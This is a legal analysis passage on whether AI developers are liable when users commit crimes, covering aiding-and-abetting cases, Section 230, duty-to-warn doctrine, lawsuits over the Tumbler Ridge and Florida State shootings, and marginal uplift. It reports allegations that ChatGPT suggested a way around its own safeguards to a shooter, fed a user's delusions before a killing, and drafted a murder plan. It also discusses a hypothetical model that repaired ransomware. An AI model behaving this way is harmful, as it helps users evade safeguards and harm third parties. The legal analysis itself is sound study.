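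The Court had also agreed to decide whether making and selling guns in the United States was a proximate cause of Mexico's losses, but it didn't need to once the aiding and abetting theory failed. The gun makers had counted eight steps between their conduct and a crime in Mexico. The appeals court had thought the losses were foreseeable. It also rejected the idea that other people's crimes automatically break the causal chain, because that would make the exception Mexico relied on worthless. The appeals court's judgment no longer stands, but the Supreme Court didn't reject that reasoning.

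The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) is harder for victims, because Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had much more specific information. Over roughly two years, a firm working for record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to copy music illegally. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified in the notices. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the amount but upheld Cox's liability for contributing to its subscribers' infringement.

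In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling against Cox. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe copyright. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service with no significant lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that for more than 50 years appeals courts had required only knowledge and a material contribution.

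Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule too narrow. She pointed out that it would protect a provider that sold an internet connection to a customer who said a competitor had cut him off for piracy. She would have applied ordinary aiding and abetting law, which sometimes infers intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, counts as intending to help even if they would rather nobody got hurt. A developer that knew exactly what the man was doing and let the model carry on could be liable under Sotomayor's approach, but probably not under the majority's, since a general-purpose model has many lawful uses and the developer never encouraged extortion.

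But the majority was interpreting copyright law, and all three decisions are about joining in someone else's wrong. The patient's main claim is that the developer was careless, which doesn't require her to prove that it knew about the man. In *Taamneh*, the Court said the family's claims might have been stronger if the family had identified a separate tort duty, and Jackson warned that the Court's principles don't necessarily apply in other contexts. Developers will still cite these cases to argue that a company with no duty to remove a known terrorist group can hardly have a duty to remove an unknown extortionist. The patient's best reply is that Twitter carried messages other people had written, whereas the developer's model wrote the repair to the ransomware.

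English civil law would help the patient less. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), the House of Lords held that a company selling twin-deck tape recorders was not liable for buyers' illegal copying, even though it could be sure that many would do it. *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish* (2015) confirmed that a helper is jointly liable only if the help is part of a common design with the wrongdoer. The clinic developer shared no common design with the wrongdoer, so in England the patient would have to rely on negligence.

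### Manuals, magazines and the First Amendment

A model's help consists of words and code, and the US First Amendment protects a good deal of speech about crime. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker means to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. Saying that a crime would be justified, or that somebody ought to commit it one day, is not incitement.

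This test often protects publishers of dangerous information. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued the magazine after he died imitating a sexual practice it had described. A jury found for her, but on appeal her case rested entirely on incitement, and the Fifth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. The article had repeatedly warned readers not to try the practice, and the majority held that describing something, even attractively, is not the same as urging people to do it.

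*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) reached the opposite result. In 1993 James Perry murdered a woman in Maryland, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The woman's former husband, who wanted to inherit the boy's money, had hired him. Perry had ordered *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, from Paladin, a mail-order publisher, and followed many of its instructions closely. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

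The families would have lost if *Brandenburg* had applied, because Perry bought the book about a year before the murders and nothing in it called for immediate action. The Fourth Circuit held that the test covers advocacy, and that detailed instructions given to help criminals are a form of assistance. Someone who explains to a burglar how to open a particular safe can be liable even though he used only words. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial, and stopped selling the book.

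*Rice* depends heavily on the publisher's purpose. To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped Perry. The judges thought a jury could have inferred its intent anyway, partly from its marketing of the book. But they thought the First Amendment probably protects publishers who merely know or foresee that some reader will misuse accurate information. A developer would base its defence mainly on this part of the opinion, since it never meant to help extortionists.

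The patient could answer that the model, unlike a book, gave the man individual help. It read his code and identified which line to change. Paladin sent the same text to every customer, and nobody there looked at Perry's plans or corrected his mistakes. Courts have less difficulty with the First Amendment when somebody gives individual help of this kind. In *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), two men supplied a program for recording illegal bets to an undercover policeman posing as a bookmaker, and the Ninth Circuit treated the program as a tool of the crime. But the two men knew what their customer wanted it for, so the case doesn't help the patient prove what the developer knew.

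Developers can also cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product under strict liability and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass, and suggested that faulty software might be a product too. The case gives the clinic developer limited help, because the developer is closer to the encyclopedia's author than to its publisher, and working code is more like a compass than like an idea. The mushroom hunters also complained that the book was wrong, whereas the patient is complaining that the model's advice worked.

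Courts have not settled whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI was not yet prepared to hold that it was. A developer could argue instead that its users have a right to receive information, which is a serious argument even if the model itself has no rights. The argument is more persuasive when the model explains how encryption works than when it repairs ransomware.

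### Whose words Section 230 covers

Section 230, which did not protect Snap in *Lemmon*, covers only information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the person libelled can sue the user but not Facebook, even if Facebook knew about the post. The protection does not depend on the service behaving well. It does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property, so Cox could not rely on it.

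The argument that it doesn't cover a model's answers is short:

1. Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that somebody else provided.
2. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it.
3. When a model composes an answer, its developer is at least partly responsible for creating that answer.
4. So Section 230 doesn't protect the developer.

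Developers can attack the third premise by pointing out that a model learned to write from text by millions of other people, that it writes only in response to what a user types, and that the man supplied most of the ransomware. But the model supplied the correction that made the program work. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit asked whether a website had materially contributed to what was unlawful about its users' content, and a model that turns broken ransomware into working ransomware seems to meet that test. The defence would be stronger if the model had only quoted a web page word for word.

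The Supreme Court could have clarified the statute in *Gonzalez v. Google*, which concerned YouTube's recommendations and was a companion case to *Taamneh*. Howe (2023) reported in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* that the justices avoided the issue because the suit was likely to fail anyway. At the hearing, Justice Gorsuch suggested that text an AI system generates goes beyond selecting or sorting other people's content and would not be protected. Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the statute, has taken the same view. The statute's wording supports this view, although Gorsuch's remark was not a ruling.

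Knowledge matters more under European law. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company hosting users' content loses its protection if it has actual knowledge of illegal content and doesn't act promptly. That protection also covers only information that users provide, so a developer would have the same difficulty showing that it covers text its model composed.

### One conversation, message by message

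What a supplier could know changes as a conversation goes on. Suppose the man in the clinic case begins by asking how programs encrypt files. Students and programmers ask this every day, so the developer learns nothing about him from the question. Next he pastes in code that locks every file on a network and asks why it keeps crashing. A person reading that message would be suspicious, although a security researcher might send it too. Finally he asks for help wording a ransom demand to a clinic.

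If a human consultant had been answering, the first reply would be innocent. By the second message, the consultant would arguably have reason to know that this customer was dangerous, which is the standard for negligent entrustment. Continuing to fix the code after seeing the ransom demand would be aiding and abetting under *Halberstam*, and under Sotomayor's reasoning a court could infer that the consultant intended to help. This help would also be far more direct than anything Twitter did for ISIS.

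The order of the messages therefore matters. *Halberstam* requires awareness at the time of the help, so if the man mentioned the clinic only after the model had fixed his code, the earlier help still wasn't given knowingly. It might still have been careless to leave his account open. If he mentioned the clinic at the start, the patient's case is much stronger. Many users who want illegal help will instead claim to be researchers or novelists.

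But no consultant was answering. The developer's computers processed all three messages, and as far as anyone can tell, no employee read them.

### Does the company know what the model processed?

The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work. If a member of the developer's safety team had read the ransom demand and left the account open, the company would have known about the man. A model isn't an employee, and the law of agency traditionally treats only people and organisations as agents, so the rule doesn't automatically extend to models.

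There is a reasonable argument for treating a company as knowing what people tell its model. A company that replaces a human adviser with a model earns money from the same work, and it would be odd if the company no longer counted as knowing what the adviser would have known. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* describes a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. However, it held only that the airline was responsible for what its chatbot told people, not that the airline knew what people had told the chatbot.

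The argument would also imply that an email provider knows about every crime its customers discuss, because its computers process every message, mostly to deliver it and filter out spam. Few people would accept that conclusion. A model does far more with a message than an email server does, since its answer depends on what the message means. Still, if processing alone were knowledge, a developer with hundreds of millions of users would know about every crime they described to the model, even if nobody at the company was aware of any of them.

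Singapore's Court of Appeal looked instead to the programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). An exchange's computers had made trades at about 250 times the market price, and the court had to decide whether the other side knew of the mistake. It asked what the programmer of that side's trading software had known or believed. On this approach, the clinic developer knows whatever its engineers knew, such as test results showing that the filter missed ransomware requests. That knowledge is valuable evidence of negligence, but it concerns a weakness in the filter rather than this man.

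American courts will probably look at whether the information reached a person, or whether the company had arranged for it to. An automated flag that put the conversation in a queue for human review would be strong evidence that the company knew, even if the reviewer never opened it. The clinic developer's filter raised no flag, so the patient probably could not prove that the company knew.

A rule that depends on knowledge rewards companies for not looking. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly solves this problem. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. An executive who switched off ransomware alerts to keep the company ignorant might qualify, but one who never paid for a good monitoring system would not. Negligence law handles the second case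 better, because the patient can argue that the company should have known.

### What a crime by the company would require

To convict someone of aiding and abetting a crime, American prosecutors generally have to prove that the person meant the crime to succeed. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held companies guilty of crimes that employees commit within their jobs and partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. But combining their knowledge doesn't create a purpose that none of them had, and courts have been reluctant to use this method to prove intent. Prosecutors in Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI will face this difficulty if they try to treat the company as an accomplice.

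*Artificial Guilt* compares two prosecutions that show what counts as evidence of purpose. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, removed explicit wording from advertisements for prostitution before publishing them, and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own rules. Its chief executive pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three other officers. FedEx kept delivering drugs for online pharmacies after officials repeatedly warned it that the pharmacies were breaking the law, but it treated them like its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case against FedEx in 2016, four days into the trial.

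The developer in the clinic case looks like FedEx in that it offers a general-purpose service and runs an ordinary business. The help the man received was much more like Backpage's, since the model worked on his particular code. At Backpage, though, people did the editing and knew why. To show purpose at the developer, a prosecutor would need something like a manager's decision to loosen the filter because extortionists were good customers. The engineer's email asking to fix the filter shows that staff knew about a weakness. If managers refused because a stricter filter would cost too much, that suggests they cared more about money than safety, but not that they wanted clinics to be attacked.

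If the patient had died, prosecutors might not need to prove purpose. Some homicide offences require only recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. *Artificial Guilt* gives the example of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whom a jury convicted of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about 30 earlier incidents and many warnings. Indiana prosecutors tried a similar theory against Ford after three people died in a fire in one of its Pintos, but the jury acquitted the company. A prosecution would probably have little chance unless the developer had ignored repeated, credible warnings about a specific danger, and a disappointing set of test results would not be enough.

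The US Justice Department has shown little interest in going further. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its criminal division, told a conference on digital assets that developers of neutral tools generally shouldn't be held responsible when other people misuse them, and that writing code "without ill-intent" is not a crime. His remarks don't bind state prosecutors or his successors.

English criminal law requires less. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load was illegally heavy, then gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Board's conviction for aiding the offence, although neither the Board nor its employee cared whether the lorry went out overloaded. One of the judges explained that a supplier can be an accomplice even if it is interested only in the profit. The Serious Crime Act 2007 also makes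 it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that one's conduct will assist it. An English prosecutor would therefore not have to show that the developer wanted the clinic to suffer, but would still have to show that somebody at the company knew what the man was doing.

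## The lawsuits over shootings and killings by ChatGPT users

In June 2025, eight months before the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, OpenAI staff reviewed some of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The company closed her account but did not tell the police. Victims and their families are now suing OpenAI, which also faces suits over killings by other ChatGPT users. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for any of these deaths.

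The plaintiffs make three kinds of claim, often in the same suit:

- Means: ChatGPT gave the killer useful information or helped with planning.
- Encouragement: ChatGPT gave the killer a reason to attack or strengthened an existing wish to.
- Reporting: OpenAI knew, or should have known, that the user was dangerous and failed to alert anyone.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself.

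According to one of the suits, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI later told Canadian officials that its reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was then its threshold for contacting the police (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). After OpenAI banned the account, she opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

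The plaintiffs agree that OpenAI flagged, reviewed and closed the account, but they dispute its explanation for not telling the police. They allege that the company's investigators thought the user posed a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and that the company twice rejected this advice. The first complaints, filed in April, alleged a "conscious decision not to warn authorities", Claims Journal (2026) reported. Thirty more followed in September, alleging that OpenAI's public relations team had overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies this and says the investigators report to him.

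The plaintiffs also sue for aiding and abetting. One amended complaint alleges that ChatGPT suggested a way around its safeguards and kept discussing violence with the attacker on her second account until the day of the attack. If OpenAI didn't know about that account, the plaintiffs will have difficulty showing that it knowingly gave this help. The negligence claim avoids this problem because the plaintiffs can argue that a careful company would have noticed a banned user coming back.

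Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. His apology doesn't establish that the law required OpenAI to alert the police. OpenAI has also made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, but federal evidence rules stop plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove earlier negligence.

### Where to hold the trial

OpenAI first asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belonged in Canada. Under forum non conveniens, a judge can decline a case that another country's courts are much better placed to hear. OpenAI argued that the shooting raised questions about British Columbia's police, schools, mental health treatment and gun regulation, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. It added that much of the evidence about causation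 is in the province, where a California court cannot compel it, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

The point about evidence is good, since the police and doctors who dealt with the shooter are in Canada. The point about the province's interests is weaker, because British Columbia has itself sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that the province's premier, David Eby, had already blamed the company for leaving mediation.

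The families could receive much less if their cases are heard in British Columbia instead of California. British Columbia's wrongful death law has traditionally compensated relatives for financial losses but not for grief, which leaves the parents of a dead child with very little. Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering. These limits may not help the families keep their cases in California. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that less generous foreign law is ordinarily not a strong reason to keep a case in the United States.

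### The motion to dismiss

In early December 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relies on a TechCrunch report, OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The company also says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. EconoTimes adds that, according to the motion, more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff.

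The refusals help OpenAI answer the means claim, because they suggest that its safeguards usually worked, though they don't show that the answers ChatGPT did give were harmless. On the reporting claim, the refusals could hurt the company, because a jury might expect a reasonable monitoring system to alert someone to a user whom the model had refused 1,800 times. How much this matters depends on what she had asked for and how many of the refusals came after the ban.

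OpenAI also says that the shooter complained about ChatGPT's newer updates, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent. This is evidence that she replaced ChatGPT with another model, but it doesn't show that the other model gave her equivalent help or that she relied on it. The plaintiffs allege that she was still using ChatGPT on the day of the shooting. Her move to a rival also can't explain why OpenAI said nothing to the police in June 2025.

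OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. Outsiders will soon be better able to assess that accusation, because on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the exchanges in the court papers. She allowed redactions only for operational guidance on weapons and references to third parties. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation as one reason for secrecy, but no Canadian authority had asked the court to seal the exchanges. The two sides still have to settle how much of the complete logs will become public. The court has scheduled a hearing on the motion to dismiss for 11 February 2027.

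### The duty to warn in *Tarasoff*

OpenAI's comparison with a psychotherapist comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. The officers questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered no further action. Two months later Poddar killed her.

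Her parents sued. A duty to control someone else's conduct usually comes from a special relationship, such as the one between a jailer and a prisoner. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient, even though the person in danger is a stranger to the therapist. If a therapist concludes that a patient seriously threatens somebody with violence, or should conclude this by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning the victim or telling the police. The court found that the campus police had no such duty because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

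The decision does not apply neatly to OpenAI. ChatGPT's users are not OpenAI's patients, and a therapist sees a limited number of people, knows their histories and is trained to assess them, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. The plaintiffs can reply that the company employed trained investigators who assessed this user. If their allegations are true, the disagreement inside OpenAI resembles the one at the university in 1969, where a superior also overruled someone who wanted to act.

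The other difficulty is that the shooter apparently named no victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had threatened no identifiable person, and it doubted that warning the neighbourhood would do any good. Under a later California statute, therapists likewise can be liable for failing to warn only if a patient made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. These limits would explain why OpenAI emphasises the 10,000 messages that mentioned neither the school nor the plaintiffs.

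*Thompson* is less persuasive when the complaint is about a failure to tell the police. Parents can do little with a warning that someone is thinking about violence, but police can visit that person. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), Washington's supreme court held that a psychiatrist's duty could extend beyond identifiable victims to anyone the patient foreseeably endangered, although the psychiatrist in that case had treated the patient for years.

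The plaintiffs might also argue that OpenAI took on a duty by monitoring conversations and adopting a policy of calling the police. The second Restatement recognises such a duty when someone undertakes a service that protects others and performs it carelessly, but only if the carelessness increased the danger, someone relied on the service, or the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed the victims. Closing the account didn't make the shooter more dangerous in any obvious way, and nobody in Tumbler Ridge was relying on OpenAI to monitor her.

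California law gives the plaintiffs a good reason not to rely only on the claim that OpenAI failed to report the shooter. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the state's supreme court confirmed that a defendant who had no part in creating a danger has no duty to protect others from it unless a special relationship exists. A defendant who helped create the danger owes the ordinary duty of care. So if ChatGPT's answers made the shooter more dangerous, the plaintiffs may not need to prove a special relationship under *Tarasoff*. Describing the whole dispute as one about a failure to warn helps OpenAI because it leaves out any part ChatGPT played in creating the danger.

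If Canadian law applies, the court would probably start from *Childs v. Desormeaux*, in which party hosts owed no duty to the people a drunk guest injured. But the judges distinguished private hosts from businesses with implied responsibilities to the public, such as bars. OpenAI is a business, so the decision protects it less than it protected the hosts. The plaintiffs would still have to persuade the court that selling a chatbot carries responsibilities like those of selling alcohol.

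Judges considering a wider duty would also have to weigh its side effects. One of the dissenting judges in *Tarasoff* feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists, go untreated and become more violent. Griffin Edwards tested this concern in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that state laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicide rates by about 5 per cent. One study of therapists can't show what a rule for chatbots would do, but it's a reason not to assume that more reporting saves lives.

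False alarms are a bigger problem for a chatbot company than for a clinic. Suppose reviewers see violent conversations from 10,000 users a year, and ten of those users will attack somebody. A company that reported all of them might help the police stop some of the ten, but it would also send officers after 9,990 people who would have hurt nobody. A high threshold for reporting is therefore not careless in itself. The strongest version of the reporting claim is the narrower one that OpenAI's own investigators singled out this user and told the company to call the police. OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of that decision, and the plaintiffs would need discovery to prove it.

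### Florida State University

The lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University involves a different kind of evidence, because the plaintiff doesn't allege that anyone at OpenAI read the conversations beforehand. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people on campus and injured others. One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, a food service company employee who was there on business. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, a student, in federal court in May 2026.

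Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) combines the three kinds of claim. She alleges that ChatGPT took part in planning the attack over several months and explained how to use the guns. She also alleges that OpenAI failed to build a product that would stop such conversations or alert a human. She argues that ChatGPT should not support or encourage a user's interest in harming others. She says the conversations as a whole "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that the student was about to hurt people, but ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never able to.

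Law360 reports that OpenAI denies it could have known of the plan or had a duty to warn. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could have found in public sources. If that is true of what ChatGPT told the gunman, it is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT gave him the means. It doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI should have noticed the danger, because a user's sequence of questions can show what he wants the facts for, even if each fact may be in a public manual.

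OpenAI also has to reconcile that sequence with its claim that the plan was unknowable. If the company means that none of its employees knew, it is probably right. But negligence law also covers what a company would have known with reasonable care, so Joshi will need to show that a system for assessing whole conversations was available and would have caught this one. She will also have to distinguish signs of an attack from the morbid curiosity of students who never hurt anybody.

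In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to adopt the *Tarasoff* duty even for psychiatrists, saying that predicting violence was too uncertain. That is a serious obstacle to a claim based only on a failure to report. But under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), people in Florida generally owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. Joshi's claims about how OpenAI designed ChatGPT fit that rule better than her claims about its failure to report.

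OpenAI has also raised a free speech defence. Joshi replied that the company can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her reply is most convincing about the failure to alert a human reviewer to a dangerous user, because an alert would not have required OpenAI to suppress any information. It is less convincing if she objects to ChatGPT answering factual questions at all. No ruling on the motion to dismiss had been reported by early December 2026.

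In a separate case, the state of Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failed to warn users of its dangers. According to Bond, this was the first suit by a state against OpenAI. A state can often win a case about misleading marketing without proving that the product caused a particular death, so this suit may avoid most of the arguments about the gunman.

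Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting. Joshi's allegations do not come close to showing the criminal purpose that prosecutors would ordinarily have to prove. The civil cases are much more likely to produce a ruling on what legal duties an AI company has to strangers.

### Soelberg and the encouragement claim

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg beat and strangled his mother, Suzanne Adams, to death in Connecticut and then killed himself. He needed no instructions from a chatbot to do this, and the suits over the deaths are mainly about what ChatGPT allegedly led him to believe.

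First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court in December 2025. According to Courthouse News, the bank alleges that ChatGPT accepted Soelberg's delusions and expanded them into a world of conspiracies and attempts on his life, with him as a warrior at its centre. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court. It alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him, and that neither of them would have died without his "relationship" with the chatbot.

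The free-choice defence is weaker here than in a planned extortion or a school shooting. Even Hart and Honoré's stricter rule covers only acts that are free, deliberate and informed. A man who kills because he wrongly believes that his victim is trying to kill him acts deliberately but on false information, and the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT supplied much of it. They would still have to prove that he would not have killed without ChatGPT. Someone who is already delusional might have found confirmation in television programmes or chance remarks. Conversations in which ChatGPT introduced an idea will be stronger evidence than ones in which he returned to an idea he already had.

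In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case brought by Soelberg's estate, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. OpenAI had relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which sometimes lets a federal court dismiss or pause a case when a state court is hearing a similar one. Seeborg thought OpenAI had treated a guideline as a requirement, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, and he found that the state case would not resolve all the claims. He decided only that the two cases could run at the same time, not whether OpenAI was careless or whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

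One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for murdering him and escaping punishment, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If the plaintiffs prove both allegations, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the plan contained only public information, because ChatGPT would also have helped create her reason for using it.

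### What *Garcia* decided about products and speech

The most useful ruling for all these plaintiffs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Megan Garcia's claims over her son's suicide to go ahead.

Conway treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. In the shooting cases, this distinction helps plaintiffs who complain that ChatGPT had no working alert or let a banned user return. It is less helpful to plaintiffs who complain that ChatGPT explained something true. Claims that ChatGPT encouraged a user fall between these, because a plaintiff could describe a chatbot's tendency to agree with everything as a design defect, while the company would describe the same conversations as expression.

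The companies had compared the chatbot's output to video games and other media that the First Amendment protects. Conway thought they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, so she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, which suggested that the First Amendment might apply differently if an AI system, not a person, decides what content to show. But Conway let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the company could have raised the defence again later in the case.

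She also held that Garcia had plausibly alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. The same state's negligence law governs Joshi's case, but a different federal judge is hearing it and doesn't have to follow Conway. The facts are also less favourable to Joshi, because Garcia's son was a user whom the company had invited to talk to its chatbots, and he harmed himself, not someone else. Conway therefore didn't decide whether a user's deliberate murder ends the developer's responsibility, or whether the developer owes any duty to a stranger. According to LMU, Colin Doyle, a law professor at Loyola, has pointed out that American law generally disfavours holding companies responsible for other people's independent acts.

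### Which claims depend on uplift

Marginal uplift matters most to the means claim. A court has to compare what the killer did with what they could have done using manuals, search engines and other people's advice. In a shooting the difference may be small, because the gun itself provides most of the ability to kill and its basic operation is widely known. By Joshi's own account, one of the gunman's two weapons failed to fire, so any advice ChatGPT gave about that weapon can't have caused her husband's death. The clinic case is stronger on this point, because the man couldn't repair his ransomware and the model did it for him.

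Jay Edelson, the lead lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge victims, rejects the comparison with search. Claims Journal quoted him as saying of the shooter's use of ChatGPT, "This is not someone typing into Google." He is right that a chatbot can tailor its answers and keep a conversation going for months. But tailored answers make a shooter more capable only if general information wouldn't have been enough. In these cases, tailoring may matter more for its effect on what the user wants to do.

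The encouragement claim concerns that effect and needs a different comparison. The plaintiff has to show that the user would probably not have attacked anyone without the chatbot's influence. This could be true even if uplift in the usual sense, the added chance that an attempt succeeds, were zero. Soelberg was always physically able to kill his mother, so showing that ChatGPT taught him nothing would not answer her estate's claim. OpenAI would have to show that he would have reached the same beliefs, or acted on them, anyway. Another company's chatbot could be relevant only if it would have encouraged him in the same way.

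The reporting claim does not depend on uplift. Even if the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used ChatGPT only as a diary, and it had refused every request for help, OpenAI's reviewers would still have read what she wrote. The plaintiffs must prove what would have happened if OpenAI had called the police. Canadian police can ask a court for a warrant to take guns from a dangerous person, but they would have needed enough evidence, and the effect of their visit would have had to last the eight months until the shooting. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist did contact the police, but they let Poddar go.

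| Claim | What the court compares | Is it an answer that the information was public? |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What the killer could have done without the model's help | Often |
| Encouragement | Whether the killer would have wanted to attack without the model's influence | No |
| Reporting | What the police or others would have done after a warning | No |

A developer can weaken the claim that it should have reported a user by not reviewing users' conversations, just as it can weaken a claim of aiding and abetting. If the killer used a downloaded open-weight model, the developer had no conversations to review, so the victims would have to argue instead that the model gave the killer means or encouragement.

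## What marginal uplift means and what it is measured against

Marginal uplift is how much using a model increases the speed, scale or chance of success of a wrongdoer's act, compared with a baseline of the tools and help he would otherwise have had. OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT told the Florida State gunman only public facts is a claim about marginal uplift. People can agree on what a model told someone and still disagree about its uplift, because they measure the increase differently or use different baselines.

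### Differences and ratios

Suppose researchers know how often people succeed at a crime with a model's help and how often similar people succeed without it. They can express the uplift in two ways:

- Difference: the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it.
- Ratio: the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it.

A model that raises a crime's success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% triples it but adds only 0.2 percentage points, or two more successful crimes per 1,000 attempts. A model that raises the rate from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds 20 percentage points, or 200 more successful crimes per 1,000 attempts.

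The difference is more useful to someone setting safety rules for a whole society, who mainly wants to know how many extra people will be hurt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms for this reason, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The ratio matters more to a victim trying to prove that a model caused her injury.

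Ratios also work poorly when the success rate without the model is zero or high. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is undefined, however rarely people succeed with it. If 80 per cent succeed without it, even a model that guaranteed success would have a ratio of only 1.25. Giving both success rates is safer, because readers can work out the difference and the ratio from them.

### More crimes without a higher success rate

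A model can increase crime without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. It might make attacks faster or cheaper, let one person attack many targets at once, or lead more people to think an attack is worth trying. A simple formula combines these effects:

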